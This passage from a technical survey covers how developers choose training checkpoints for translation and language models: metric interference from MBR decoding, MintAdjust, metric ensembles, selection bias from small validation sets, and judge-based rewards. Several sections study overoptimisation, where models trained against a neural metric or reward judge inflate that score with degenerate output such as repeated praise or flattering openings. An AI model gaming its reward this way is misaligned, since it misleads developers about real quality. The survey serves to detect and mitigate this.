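Each model came first on the metric used to select its training data. Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics favour such models, but their other results don't support this. In the other three directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), the model trained on data selected with COMET-Kiwi came first on all three metrics. In German–English, the models trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX-23 scored worse on those same metrics than the model trained on random data. Filtering the data once with a metric therefore doesn't reliably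 inflate scores on that metric.

### Interference through decoding

MBR decoding puts much more pressure on the metric because it applies the metric to every sentence. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a seven-billion-parameter translation model, and let one metric at a time choose among them. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. These are the English–Chinese results:

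| Metric used for decoding | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMET-Kiwi | MetricX-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |

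Decoding with COMET-22 raised COMET-Kiwi but lowered chrF by 3.5 points, although chrF had agreed with COMET-22 more closely than COMET-Kiwi had on ordinary translations. BLEURT, which had agreed with COMET-22 most closely, fell slightly in this translation direction but rose in the other three. Agreement on ordinary translations is therefore a poor guide to which metrics will also rise when a system optimises one of them.

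Pombal and colleagues first compared individual sentences from the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, using greedy decoding so that no metric influenced the difference. COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of sentences. When they compared COMET-22 decoding with greedy decoding, the share fell to about 63%, and in about a third of sentences COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET-22 still rose by almost two points on average. Decoding with BLEURT, which did not use COMET-22, also inflated COMET-22 relative to chrF, though less strongly.

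They conclude from this that a related metric may be as misleading as the optimised one. But chrF is a doubtful standard because it penalises rephrasing, and they concede that rule-based metrics may be biased against rephrased translations. They did find the same distortion in COMET-22 when they compared it with human ratings from WMT 2024, but that test only covered a system that had used COMET for decoding. It didn't cover BLEURT decoding scored by COMET-22, which is the case that resembles choosing a checkpoint with a second neural metric.

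Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) make this missing comparison in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They found the same pattern in automatic scores: each metric gave its highest scores to translations chosen with that metric and its next highest to those chosen with related metrics, while rule-based scores fell. Their MQM ratings showed that neural metrics overestimated quality even for translations chosen with a different neural metric. In an earlier study of this kind of decoding, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), professional translators rated translations chosen with BLEURT significantly higher than those from beam search. A metric can therefore overstate an improvement that is partly real.

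### How closely COMET-Kiwi follows COMET

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) report another set of English–German scores in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used M2M100, a 418-million-parameter translation model, with 256 candidates per sentence. From their figures and those of Pombal and colleagues, we can calculate how much COMET-Kiwi rose for each point gained by the metric used for decoding.

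| Study and direction | Decoding with COMET | Decoding with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, English–Chinese | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Pombal and colleagues, English–German | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Pombal and colleagues, German–English | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Pombal and colleagues, Chinese–English | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Soetedjo and colleagues, English–German | 0.61 | 0.17 |

COMET-Kiwi followed COMET more closely than it followed BLEURT every time. Part of the difference could be due to scale, since a point of COMET and a point of BLEURT aren't the same amount of quality. Decoding with COMET might also produce better translations. In the experiments of Pombal and colleagues, COMET-Kiwi scored the translations chosen with COMET above those chosen with BLEURT in all four directions. But the reference-based MetricX-23 scored BLEURT's choices higher in three directions and equal in the fourth. Google developed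 both BLEURT and MetricX, so apart from that tie, each evaluation metric gave higher scores to translations chosen with a metric from its own developers. The margins are small, but the choice of evaluation metric would have changed which method a developer preferred.

Soetedjo and colleagues emphasise the drop in rule-based scores, with BLEU falling by as much as 2.649 points when they used BLEURT to choose the translations. That figure comes from a version of MBR decoding that compared each candidate with only four others. Decoding was poor in that setting with every metric, and even BLEU decoding lost 1.693 BLEU points. With 256 comparisons, BLEURT decoding lost 1.380 BLEU points, while BLEU decoding gained 0.900. COMET decoding lost only 0.500 BLEU points, and chrF rose by 0.545, which suggests that some of COMET's eight-point gain was real. The study has no human ratings, so we can't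 tell how much.

Their remedy treats the table of scores between candidates as a signal mixed with noise and keeps only its one to three strongest patterns. With BLEURT and a single pattern, this recovered 0.56 of the 1.38 lost BLEU points, but with COMET it recovered nothing. The method can smooth out erratic scores, but an error that a metric makes consistently is likely to be part of the strongest pattern, which the method keeps.

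### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which estimates what an optimised metric would have scored without the interference. It needs no human ratings and works in three steps:

1. Score translations from a system that no metric has influenced, using COMET-22 and several other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict each COMET-22 score from the other metrics' scores.
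3. Score the optimised system's translations with the other metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of the real COMET-22 score.

The main version uses chrF, COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-23 as the other metrics and trains the forest on Tower-v2's greedy translations. All the neural inputs are related to COMET-22, but Pombal and colleagues expect the distortions from these metrics to be milder and to partly cancel out.

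WMT 2024 provided a natural test. Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. The test uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently people and a metric prefer one system to another. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value from a significance test on the human ratings and $p^m_{ij}$ the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. The pair then contributes

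$$1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|$$

so p-values of 0.02 and 0.10 give 0.92. The table shows averages for pairs that include Tower-v2. The second column covers only its comparisons with three strong language models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score used for ranking | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
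| MetricX-23 | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET-22 | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust came first in both columns, but it beat the uncorrected COMET-22 by only 0.0001 across all systems and 0.0071 among the strong ones. Japanese–Chinese alone accounts for about 60% of the 0.0071 margin. Across all systems, the correction lowered accuracy for English–Ukrainian from 0.81 to 0.72. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from the other WMT systems reached 0.8656 across all systems. Pombal and colleagues found that version by trying 18 combinations on the same test data, so some of its advantage may be luck.

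The results for single metrics matter more for checkpoint selection. Replacing COMET-22 with COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET or MetricX-23 made the rankings slightly worse, even though Tower-v2 had optimised COMET. chrF did much worse than any of them. But these comparisons involve systems from different teams, for which Kocmi and colleagues advise against chrF, so they are weak evidence of how well chrF ranks checkpoints from one run.

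Developers could adapt MintAdjust to checkpoints by training its random forest on translations the model produced before it was trained on the neural metric. A random forest averages scores from its training data, so it could never score a sentence above the highest score in that data. This cap would limit score inflation, but it could also hide real progress.

### Averaging two metrics on different scales

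Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used two neural metrics together to choose checkpoints. They trained translation models on MQM annotations from WMT 2020 and 2021, lowering the probability of the passages that translators had marked as wrong. There was no neural metric in the training objective. Every 500 steps they scored about 2,000 validation sentences with MetricX-23 and COMET-20, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest value of

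$$A = \frac{\text{MetricX} - \text{COMET}}{2}$$

The formula has a minus sign because the two scales run in opposite directions. Combining the metrics was meant to avoid overfitting to the quirks of either one, but the formula treats one point of MetricX as equal to one point of COMET, even though MetricX-23 runs from 0 to 25 and all the COMET-20 scores in the paper lie between 0 and 1.

The published test scores show how unequally this weights the two metrics in the average. Across the nine English–German models, MetricX scores vary by 1.321 points and COMET scores by 0.084, so MetricX has about 16 times the influence. In Chinese–English, the ranges are 0.973 and 0.224, a ratio of about four. Two of the Chinese–English models show the effect this can have. One used ordinary fine-tuning on the submitted translations, and the other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from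 pairs of better and worse translations.

| Model | MetricX-23 | COMET-20 | Raw average $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.072 | 0.113 | 1.980 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.253 | 0.255 | 1.999 |

The raw average ranks DPO above ordinary fine-tuning. An average that gave the two metrics equal influence would reverse that ranking, because DPO's lead on MetricX is 19% of the range across the nine models, while its deficit on COMET is 63% of the range. COMET can still change the order under the raw average when MetricX scores are nearly equal, as it does for two English–German models that differ by only 0.009 on MetricX. If checkpoints vary in the same proportions as these finished models, MetricX will determine most choices, and COMET will mainly affect near-ties.

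MetricX is also the less independent of the two. Its developers fine-tuned it on the same 2020 and 2021 MQM ratings that Zhang and colleagues used for training, whereas COMET-20 was not trained on them. Interference can therefore arise through shared ratings even when the training objective includes no neural metric. Zhang and colleagues mention this difference as a reason for using both metrics, but the raw average gives most of the weight to MetricX.

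The usual correction is to subtract each metric's mean over all checkpoints and divide by its standard deviation. Like the division in GRPO, this can magnify noise if one metric hardly changes during a run. A fixed conversion rate between the metrics avoids this problem. In the figures from Kocmi and colleagues given earlier, 0.56 points of COMET-22 and 1.63 points of chrF both correspond to 80% agreement with human rankings, so one COMET-22 point is equivalent to about three chrF points. This rate is only approximate for a model trained on COMET, because interference inflates its COMET scores.

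### Ensembles, ranks and floors

An ensemble combines several metrics, but it can't cancel errors that they share. If $k$ metrics have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four metrics reduce the variance to 0.625 of its original size, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5. Two metrics with unrelated errors reach 0.5. Adding a fourth metric related to COMET therefore helps much less than adding one that makes different mistakes.

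Large language models used as judges may make different mistakes from other neural metrics. When Pombal and colleagues decoded from Chinese into English with Prometheus 2, one such judge, the Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell from 81.58 to 80.78. That fall would have been a reason not to optimise the judge. The reverse is less reassuring, because decoding with COMET-22 raised the Prometheus score slightly, to 3.58.

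Kovacs and colleagues tested ensembles of metrics to choose translations. In the human evaluation, decoding with an ensemble produced better translations than decoding with a single metric. Their best ensemble included rule-based metrics and used rank averaging, in which each metric ranks the candidates and the one with the best average rank is chosen. This avoids having to reconcile the metrics' different scales. The result supports mixing neural and rule-based metrics, though applying it to checkpoints is an inference.

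Ranks discard the size of each difference, and this loss matters more for checkpoints than for candidate translations. A checkpoint whose chrF drops from 23 to 2 may rank only one place below one whose chrF drops to 22. If the neural metrics rank the collapsed checkpoint first, one bad chrF rank may not exclude it.

Developers can deal with collapse directly by setting a floor on a rule-based metric. They reject any checkpoint whose BLEU or chrF has fallen too far below the starting model's, then use a neural metric to choose among the rest. This avoids using the rule-based metric to rank good checkpoints, which it does poorly.

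| Remedy | Extra work | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated neural metric | One more network to run | Errors shared through ratings or encoders |
| Average of several neural metrics | One network per metric, and a common scale | Shared errors, or one metric dominating |
| Rank averaging with rule-based metrics | One network per neural metric, and references | A collapse may cost only a few places |
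| Neural metric with a rule-based floor | One network, and references | Shared errors among checkpoints above the floor |

Each extra metric adds a manageable amount of scoring. In the earlier example of a 10,000-step run, it has to score 20,000 validation translations, while a GRPO run of that length with 12 samples per sentence scores at least 120,000 translations during training. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. The largest COMET-Kiwi from 2023 has 10.5 billion parameters and needs at least 44 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to Hugging Face's *wmt23-cometkiwi-da-xxl* page. The larger size doesn't make the metric independent either. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* that their new models agree with human ratings much better than the 2022 version did, but they built the new models on that version.

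These rules can select different checkpoints, as the invented run with six checkpoints shows. Checkpoint 4 scored highest on the second neural metric, although checkpoint 3 was slightly better. Averaging the checkpoints' ranks on that metric and the rule-based one also puts checkpoint 4 first, while averaging their scores leaves checkpoints 3 and 4 tied.

Suppose instead that the developers set a floor at the starting model's rule-based score of 40. This excludes checkpoints 5 and 6, so even selecting by the training metric gives checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 6, whose quality is 66. With a looser floor of 34, 15% below the starting score, all six checkpoints pass and checkpoint 6 again scores highest on the training metric. Checkpoint 4 scores highest on the second neural metric under either floor. A strict floor would have rejected Shu and colleagues' Japanese model, which readers liked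 about as well as the original, so a loose floor combined with a second neural metric is safer.

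## How many examples and checkpoints does a reliable choice need?

Floors and second metrics guard against systematic error but not against luck. Even if a metric had no systematic error, part of the highest checkpoint score would probably come from validation sentences that happened to suit that checkpoint.

### Why the winning score is too high

Let $\mu_k$ be the average score that checkpoint $k$ would get on all the sentences it might be given, and $X_k$ its score on the validation set. For any one checkpoint, $X_k$ is too high as often as it is too low, and on average it equals $\mu_k$. As *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, this stops being true once someone picks the best of many. If $w$ is the checkpoint with the highest validation score, then

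$$\mathbb{E}[X_w] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k X_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k \mu_k \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest score is at least as high as the truly best checkpoint's score. The second holds because no winner can be better than the best checkpoint. The winner's score is therefore too high on average unless the same checkpoint would win on every validation set.

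The size of the bias is easiest to work out when all $K$ checkpoints are equally good and their noise is independent and normally distributed. If the scores of single sentences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and there are $n$ sentences, then

$$\text{bias} = m_K \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200. The approximation $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is common but somewhat too high, giving 3.26 for 200.

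The long GRPO schedule for NLLB-200 includes 200 evaluations on the same 100 sentences. With the earlier standard error of 1.5 points (for $\sigma = 15$), the bias is 4.1 points. The table gives the bias in points for other settings.

| Checkpoints | 100 sentences | 400 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

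Halving the bias takes four times as many sentences. Getting the same reduction from fewer checkpoints would mean keeping only about seven of the 200. (BLEU and chrF++ pool their counts over the whole set, so the formula is only approximate for them.)

A checkpoint can be a good choice even if its score is inflated. In this example all the checkpoints are equally good, so the choice loses no quality, although the winner looks 4.1 points better than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, likewise finds the largest bias when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), the bias builds up while no model has a clear lead and becomes negligible once one does.

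### Checkpoints share most of their luck

The 4.1 points assume independent noise, which is unrealistic for checkpoints from one run. If the 100 sentences are unusually easy, every checkpoint gains. That part of the luck raises all the scores together and has no effect on which one comes first. If any two checkpoints' sentence scores have a correlation of $\rho$, only the unshared part remains:

$$\text{bias} = m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

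A correlation of 0.9 reduces the bias from 4.1 points to 1.3, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces it to 0.4. Neighbouring checkpoints are even more alike. The models at steps 5,000 and 5,050 will translate many sentences identically, so 200 checkpoints give far fewer than 200 independent chances of a lucky score. Checkpoints from opposite ends of a run may be less alike, especially if training on the neural metric has changed the model's wording.

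In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much shared luck matters, using their own program for choosing among models of tabular data, which had been picking the model with the best test score. The measured inflation grew from 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with two candidates to 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of the 1.30 points that the $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ formula predicts for independent scores. Part of the gap arises because they compared the winner with a model already well chosen on validation data, while the formula compares it with the average candidate. Because their candidates were different kinds of model, checkpoints from one run should share even more of their luck than these candidates did.

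### How many sentences separate two checkpoints?

Checkpoints are also easier to rank when their scores rise and fall together on the same sentences, because the difference between them then varies less from sentence to sentence. If each checkpoint's sentence scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two sets of scores have correlation $\rho$, the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 6.7 points with $\sigma = 15$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Developers can measure it by subtracting one checkpoint's sentence scores from the other's and taking the standard deviation of the results.

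Suppose one checkpoint is truly 1 point better than another. For a 95% chance of ranking it first, the validation set needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 6.7}{1}\right)^2 \approx 122 \text{ sentences}$$

A half-point difference requires about 490 examples, four times as many as a 1-point difference. If the two checkpoints' scores were unrelated, even the 1-point difference would require about 1,200.

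If the best of 200 checkpoints is at least 1 point better than each of the others, about 550 sentences are enough to keep the chance of choosing a worse one below 5%. A set of 100 sentences is too small for that, but it is more than enough to detect a collapse like the one in Tibetan, where chrF++ fell by more than 20 points.

These figures assume that each sentence is a separate piece of evidence. Ten sentences from one news article share a topic and a style, so they provide less evidence than ten sentences from different articles.

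### When more checkpoints help

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, tested the effect of choosing from more checkpoints of the same training run. Their models used recordings of a viewer's brain activity to predict which emotion a film clip had evoked. For each run, the researchers chose from either five or 80 checkpoints using one group of clips, then scored the choice on another group. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from five checkpoints to 80 for a graph-based model.

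| Recordings | Clips used to choose | Other clips |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, trained and tested on one session | +6.24 | −1.24 |
| SEED, separate sessions | +8.06 | +4.47 |
| SEED-IV, separate sessions | +7.95 | +4.27 |
| SEED-V, separate sessions | +9.08 | +2.75 |

In the first row, each group had only three clips, and the apparent gain vanished on the other group. The fall of 1.24 is within the margin of error. In the other rows, between 30% and 55% of the gain was real, but both groups of clips came from the session on which the model was being tested. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints on a different session, comparing 80 checkpoints instead of five made no clear difference. Comparing more checkpoints seems to help only when the validation examples closely resemble the material the model will be used on.

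Developers differ widely in how many checkpoints they compare and how many examples they use. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development items and fixed the choice before running the 945 final items. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes scoring many neighbouring checkpoints on a quick test of 19 items. The scores ranged from 14 to 19, and each of the two released models had the highest score in its run.

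A model that passes each item 90% of the time would vary by about 1.3 items by chance, so much of that range could be noise. The unbroken series of checkpoints scoring at least 18 in each run is better evidence, because chance can easily produce one high score but is less likely to produce several in a row.

### Validation budgets in supervised fine-tuning

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured directly what extra validation examples are worth. They took 60 finished runs in which language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters had learned to solve maths problems from worked answers. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. They compared three selection rules:

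- Generated accuracy is the share of validation questions that the checkpoint answers correctly.
- Checkpoint agreement needs no correct answers. For each question, it finds the answer that the run's checkpoints give most often, then counts how often each checkpoint gives that answer.
- Likelihood is the probability that the checkpoint assigns to the model answer, which is the usual validation loss.

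The table shows how much more accurate the chosen checkpoint was than the last one, in percentage points, on separate test questions.

| Validation examples | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305–313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

Using ten times as many examples improved the first two rules by about 0.3 points and did almost nothing for likelihood. With the full set, both rules clearly beat likelihood, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Likelihood did worse than the last checkpoint, and more data did not help because the problem was systematic. The checkpoint that assigned the highest probability to the model answers was often not the one that solved the most problems.

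Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 new runs with commonsense questions. With 1,024 examples instead of 32, the checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy scored 0.87 points higher, and those chosen by agreement scored 0.27 points higher. Both methods again did about as well as the last checkpoint. With 32 examples, choosing by generated accuracy was therefore about 0.8 points worse than using the last checkpoint.

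They also measured how much of the best checkpoint's advantage was luck. For each of 75 runs, they split the test questions in half and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. The chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost the whole advantage was luck, even with at least 250 questions in each half.

These were ordinary training runs with a steadily shrinking learning rate, so the late checkpoints probably differed little and the last one was a safe choice. After training on a neural metric, the last checkpoint may be the worst. The benefit of extra examples should carry over better to that setting, since it depends mainly on noise.

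Choosing the checkpoint whose outputs agree most with those of the others is useful for languages without reference translations, but it can fail when the training objective is a neural metric. If a model produces the same praise for a hotel during most of its run, the collapsed checkpoints will agree with one another, and the method will choose one of them over the good ones.

### How often to evaluate

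More frequent evaluation can also end a bad run sooner. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for shared computing clusters that ends a job after its evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps its best checkpoint, and gives its processors to someone else.

All the results come from simulated workloads. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs trained on a reward model. Of those, 60% were overoptimised: their quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the run and then fell. In the rest, quality kept rising. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimised jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones.

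The error rates depended heavily on noise. The simulated quality fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak, and the table shows the error rates as the noise in each evaluation approached that size.

| Standard deviation of noise | Overoptimised jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

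Going from 0.05 to 0.01 would take 25 times as many validation examples. Stopping after a single fall is riskier. It ended 127 simulated runs, although only about 96 were overoptimised. Requiring four falls ended only two, because the runs finished before four falls could occur.

Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% at intervals of 30%. But a stopping rule tuned for six evaluations won't work unchanged for 200. If quality is level and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order, so two successive falls are almost certain to occur somewhere in 200 evaluations. The rule would have to require six successive falls to keep the risk of a false stop below about 4%.

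The simulated noise was also independent from one evaluation to the next, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper does not yet test EvalStop on records of real training runs.

### Choosing from the training log

It is also possible to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only data logged during training. For each checkpoint, the method ranks the questions from the previous 100 steps by how little probability the model gave its own answers. It keeps the most uncertain few per cent, averages the rewards the model earned on them, and chooses the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that easy questions no longer distinguish one checkpoint from another.

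They tested this on maths problems with three models of up to a billion parameters, three training sets and four benchmarks. Their method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 comparisons, compared with seven for the last checkpoint. They chose the percentage of questions to keep by checking accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four benchmarks, so these results probably make the method look better than it is. Some of the largest gains were on a competition with only a few dozen problems, where 2.5 to 5 points means one or two more correct answers.

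The samples are also small. At eight questions per step, 100 steps cover 800 questions, and the most uncertain 3% are just 24. Each checkpoint is judged on different questions, so one can score higher just because its questions were easier, which a fixed validation set would prevent.

A more basic objection for a model trained on a neural metric is that the method relies on the training reward. In maths, a reward for a correct answer is hard to fake. But if BLEURT is the reward and overrates praise for hotels, it will do so on uncertain sentences as well as easy ones.

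### What scoring costs

Rule-based metrics are faster to compute than neural ones, but scoring often takes less time than generating the translations, which developers must do whichever metric they use. The translation model generates one token at a time, with a decoder pass for each, while a metric like COMET processes a finished translation in a single pass. A neural metric about the size of the translation model therefore adds fairly little time, though the largest COMET-Kiwi would not have fitted on the single 24-gigabyte GPU that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used.

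Using 550 sentences for all 200 checkpoints would require 110,000 translations, almost as many as the 120,000 that the run samples for training. Developers could produce fewer translations by working in two stages. They could score every checkpoint on 100 sentences, then score the best ten on 2,000 new ones, for a total of 40,000 translations. The second set has to be new, or the luck that put a checkpoint on the shortlist would count again. For BLEU or chrF, the 2,100 reference translations may cost more than generating the 40,000 translations to be scored.

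People can then judge the shortlist, but telling similar checkpoints apart takes many judgements. Suppose readers who have a preference choose the better checkpoint 60% of the time. Detecting this with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 194 pairs, not counting ties. If a quarter of pairs are ties, each comparison needs about 260 pairs. Comparing three checkpoints with one another then needs 780 pairs, or 13 hours of work at a minute per pair. Fifty pairs are enough to confirm a gain as large as the one in Traditional Chinese, or to detect a collapse.

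### Smoothing scores and averaging weights

Smoothing reduces noise without new translations by replacing each checkpoint's score with the average of, say, its own score and those of its four nearest neighbours. If the noise that checkpoints don't all share were independent between them, this would reduce it by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, about as much as using five times as many sentences. The real reduction is smaller because neighbours share some of that noise.

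Scores also vary because the model changes from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. When they averaged scores over checkpoints, their small experiments better predicted which training data would suit larger models.

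Smoothing works best when quality changes slowly, as it does near the peak of the overoptimisation curve. It can hide a sudden collapse, since averaging one bad checkpoint with four good ones may still give an acceptable score. Any minimum score should therefore apply to each checkpoint's raw score.

Checkpoint averaging is a different technique that averages the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints to make a new model, so the result depends less on any one of them. The new model needs its own evaluation, and the average should leave out checkpoints from after a collapse. Chang and colleagues mention weight averaging as a related method but did not test it.

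### Fixing the rule in advance

Every option that developers try after seeing the scores adds another chance of a lucky result. Four metrics, three smoothing windows and two floors make 24 selection rules, and choosing whichever gives the best result brings back the bias that a separate validation set was meant to remove. It is safer to fix the metric and its settings, the sentences to score, the evaluation interval, any smoothing or floor, and the tie-breaking rule before training starts.

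Every method in a comparison should use the same rule for choosing checkpoints. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, kept each method's checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and used benchmark scores only for reporting. If a competing method got worse late in training, an earlier, better checkpoint could still represent it.

Developers who train the winning checkpoint further need new sentences to evaluate the update. The winner's old score includes the luck that made it win, and the updated model may not be as lucky on the same sentences. Under the assumptions of *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026), reusing those sentences tends to make an update look less useful than it is, although the paper also constructs a case in which reuse makes the update look more useful than it is.

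## How are checkpoints chosen for language models, images and speech?

Developers who train a language model against a reward model face the same problem as developers of translation systems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job: both take a model's output and return a score that should match human judgement. They differ mainly in breadth. COMET-Kiwi scores only translations, while a reward model has to score answers to almost any request, and sometimes whether refusing was right. Researchers in the two fields rarely build on each other's work, and in Gehrmann's count fewer than 10% of citations crossed between them.

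To show what this separation costs, Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi on a test designed for reward models. The judge sees two translations and has to pick the one that people rated higher. These are the percentages of correct picks on the harder part of the test:

| Judge | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
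| Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMET-Kiwi (550 million parameters) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMET-Kiwi beat two much larger language models on translations into Chinese, but on translations into English it scored little better than the 50 expected from guessing. Developers choosing a model to score their checkpoints therefore need to test both kinds in the language they are working with. Gehrmann still advises against replacing one kind with the other.

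Two language models used as judges can also make many of the same errors. Gehrmann asked several models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and they matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 89% of cases, while human raters agreed with each other in only 73%. If both models match the human label 72% of the time, they must both differ from it on about 22% of summaries, compared with only 8% if their errors were unrelated. Some of these shared differences are probably mistakes in the human labels, but a developer who trains against one model and selects checkpoints with the other still gets a less independent check than they might expect from two different companies' models.

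### Language models trained against a judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a clear case of overoptimisation with a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. The judge and the model being trained each had four billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, the later checkpoint would win about 72% of comparisons under the training judge and 15% under the reference judge. This divergence fits the overoptimisation curve described earlier, though a lower reference rating doesn't prove that people would like the answers less.

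The damage also varies with the subject. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the score from the stronger judge fell more steeply on science questions than on the medical questions described earlier, dropping 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

For runs like these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends going back to the last checkpoint at which the win rate was still improving. The win rate is the share of held-out prompts on which the model's answer beats the one it gave before reinforcement learning. The guide also recommends reading the 20 answers with the highest reward to see what they have in common, such as flattering openings or constant bullet points. The win rate helps only if the reward model doesn't decide which answer wins.

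### PragReST: selecting by the training reward

*PragReST*, the method mentioned earlier for teaching implied meaning, instead selects checkpoints by the training reward. In one test question, someone calls a town "a chimney", meaning that it is dirty. The model writes its own practice questions and reference answers, and keeps the 3,000 it rates highest. It is then trained on its own worked answers, and after that with GRPO, using eight sampled answers per question.

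The judge is the original model from before any of this training. It sees the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and replies yes or no. An answer counts as correct if

$$m = p(\text{yes}) - p(\text{no}) > 0.8$$

so the judge has to be at least 90% sure if it gives no probability to other words. Correct answers earn most of the reward, and correct formatting earns the rest.

The training program saves a checkpoint at every step. With 3,000 questions, batches of 128 and four passes through the data, a run has at most 94 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers the same set of about 600 new questions, which the model also wrote, and the judge marks the answers using the same threshold. The checkpoint with the most correct answers is chosen, or the later one if there is a tie.

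All checkpoints are tested on the same questions, unlike in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, but the judge still makes errors. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 80%. Of the answers the judge accepted, 22% were wrong. The researchers used this check to set the threshold for GRPO, so it doesn't measure how accurate the judge was after the model had trained against it.

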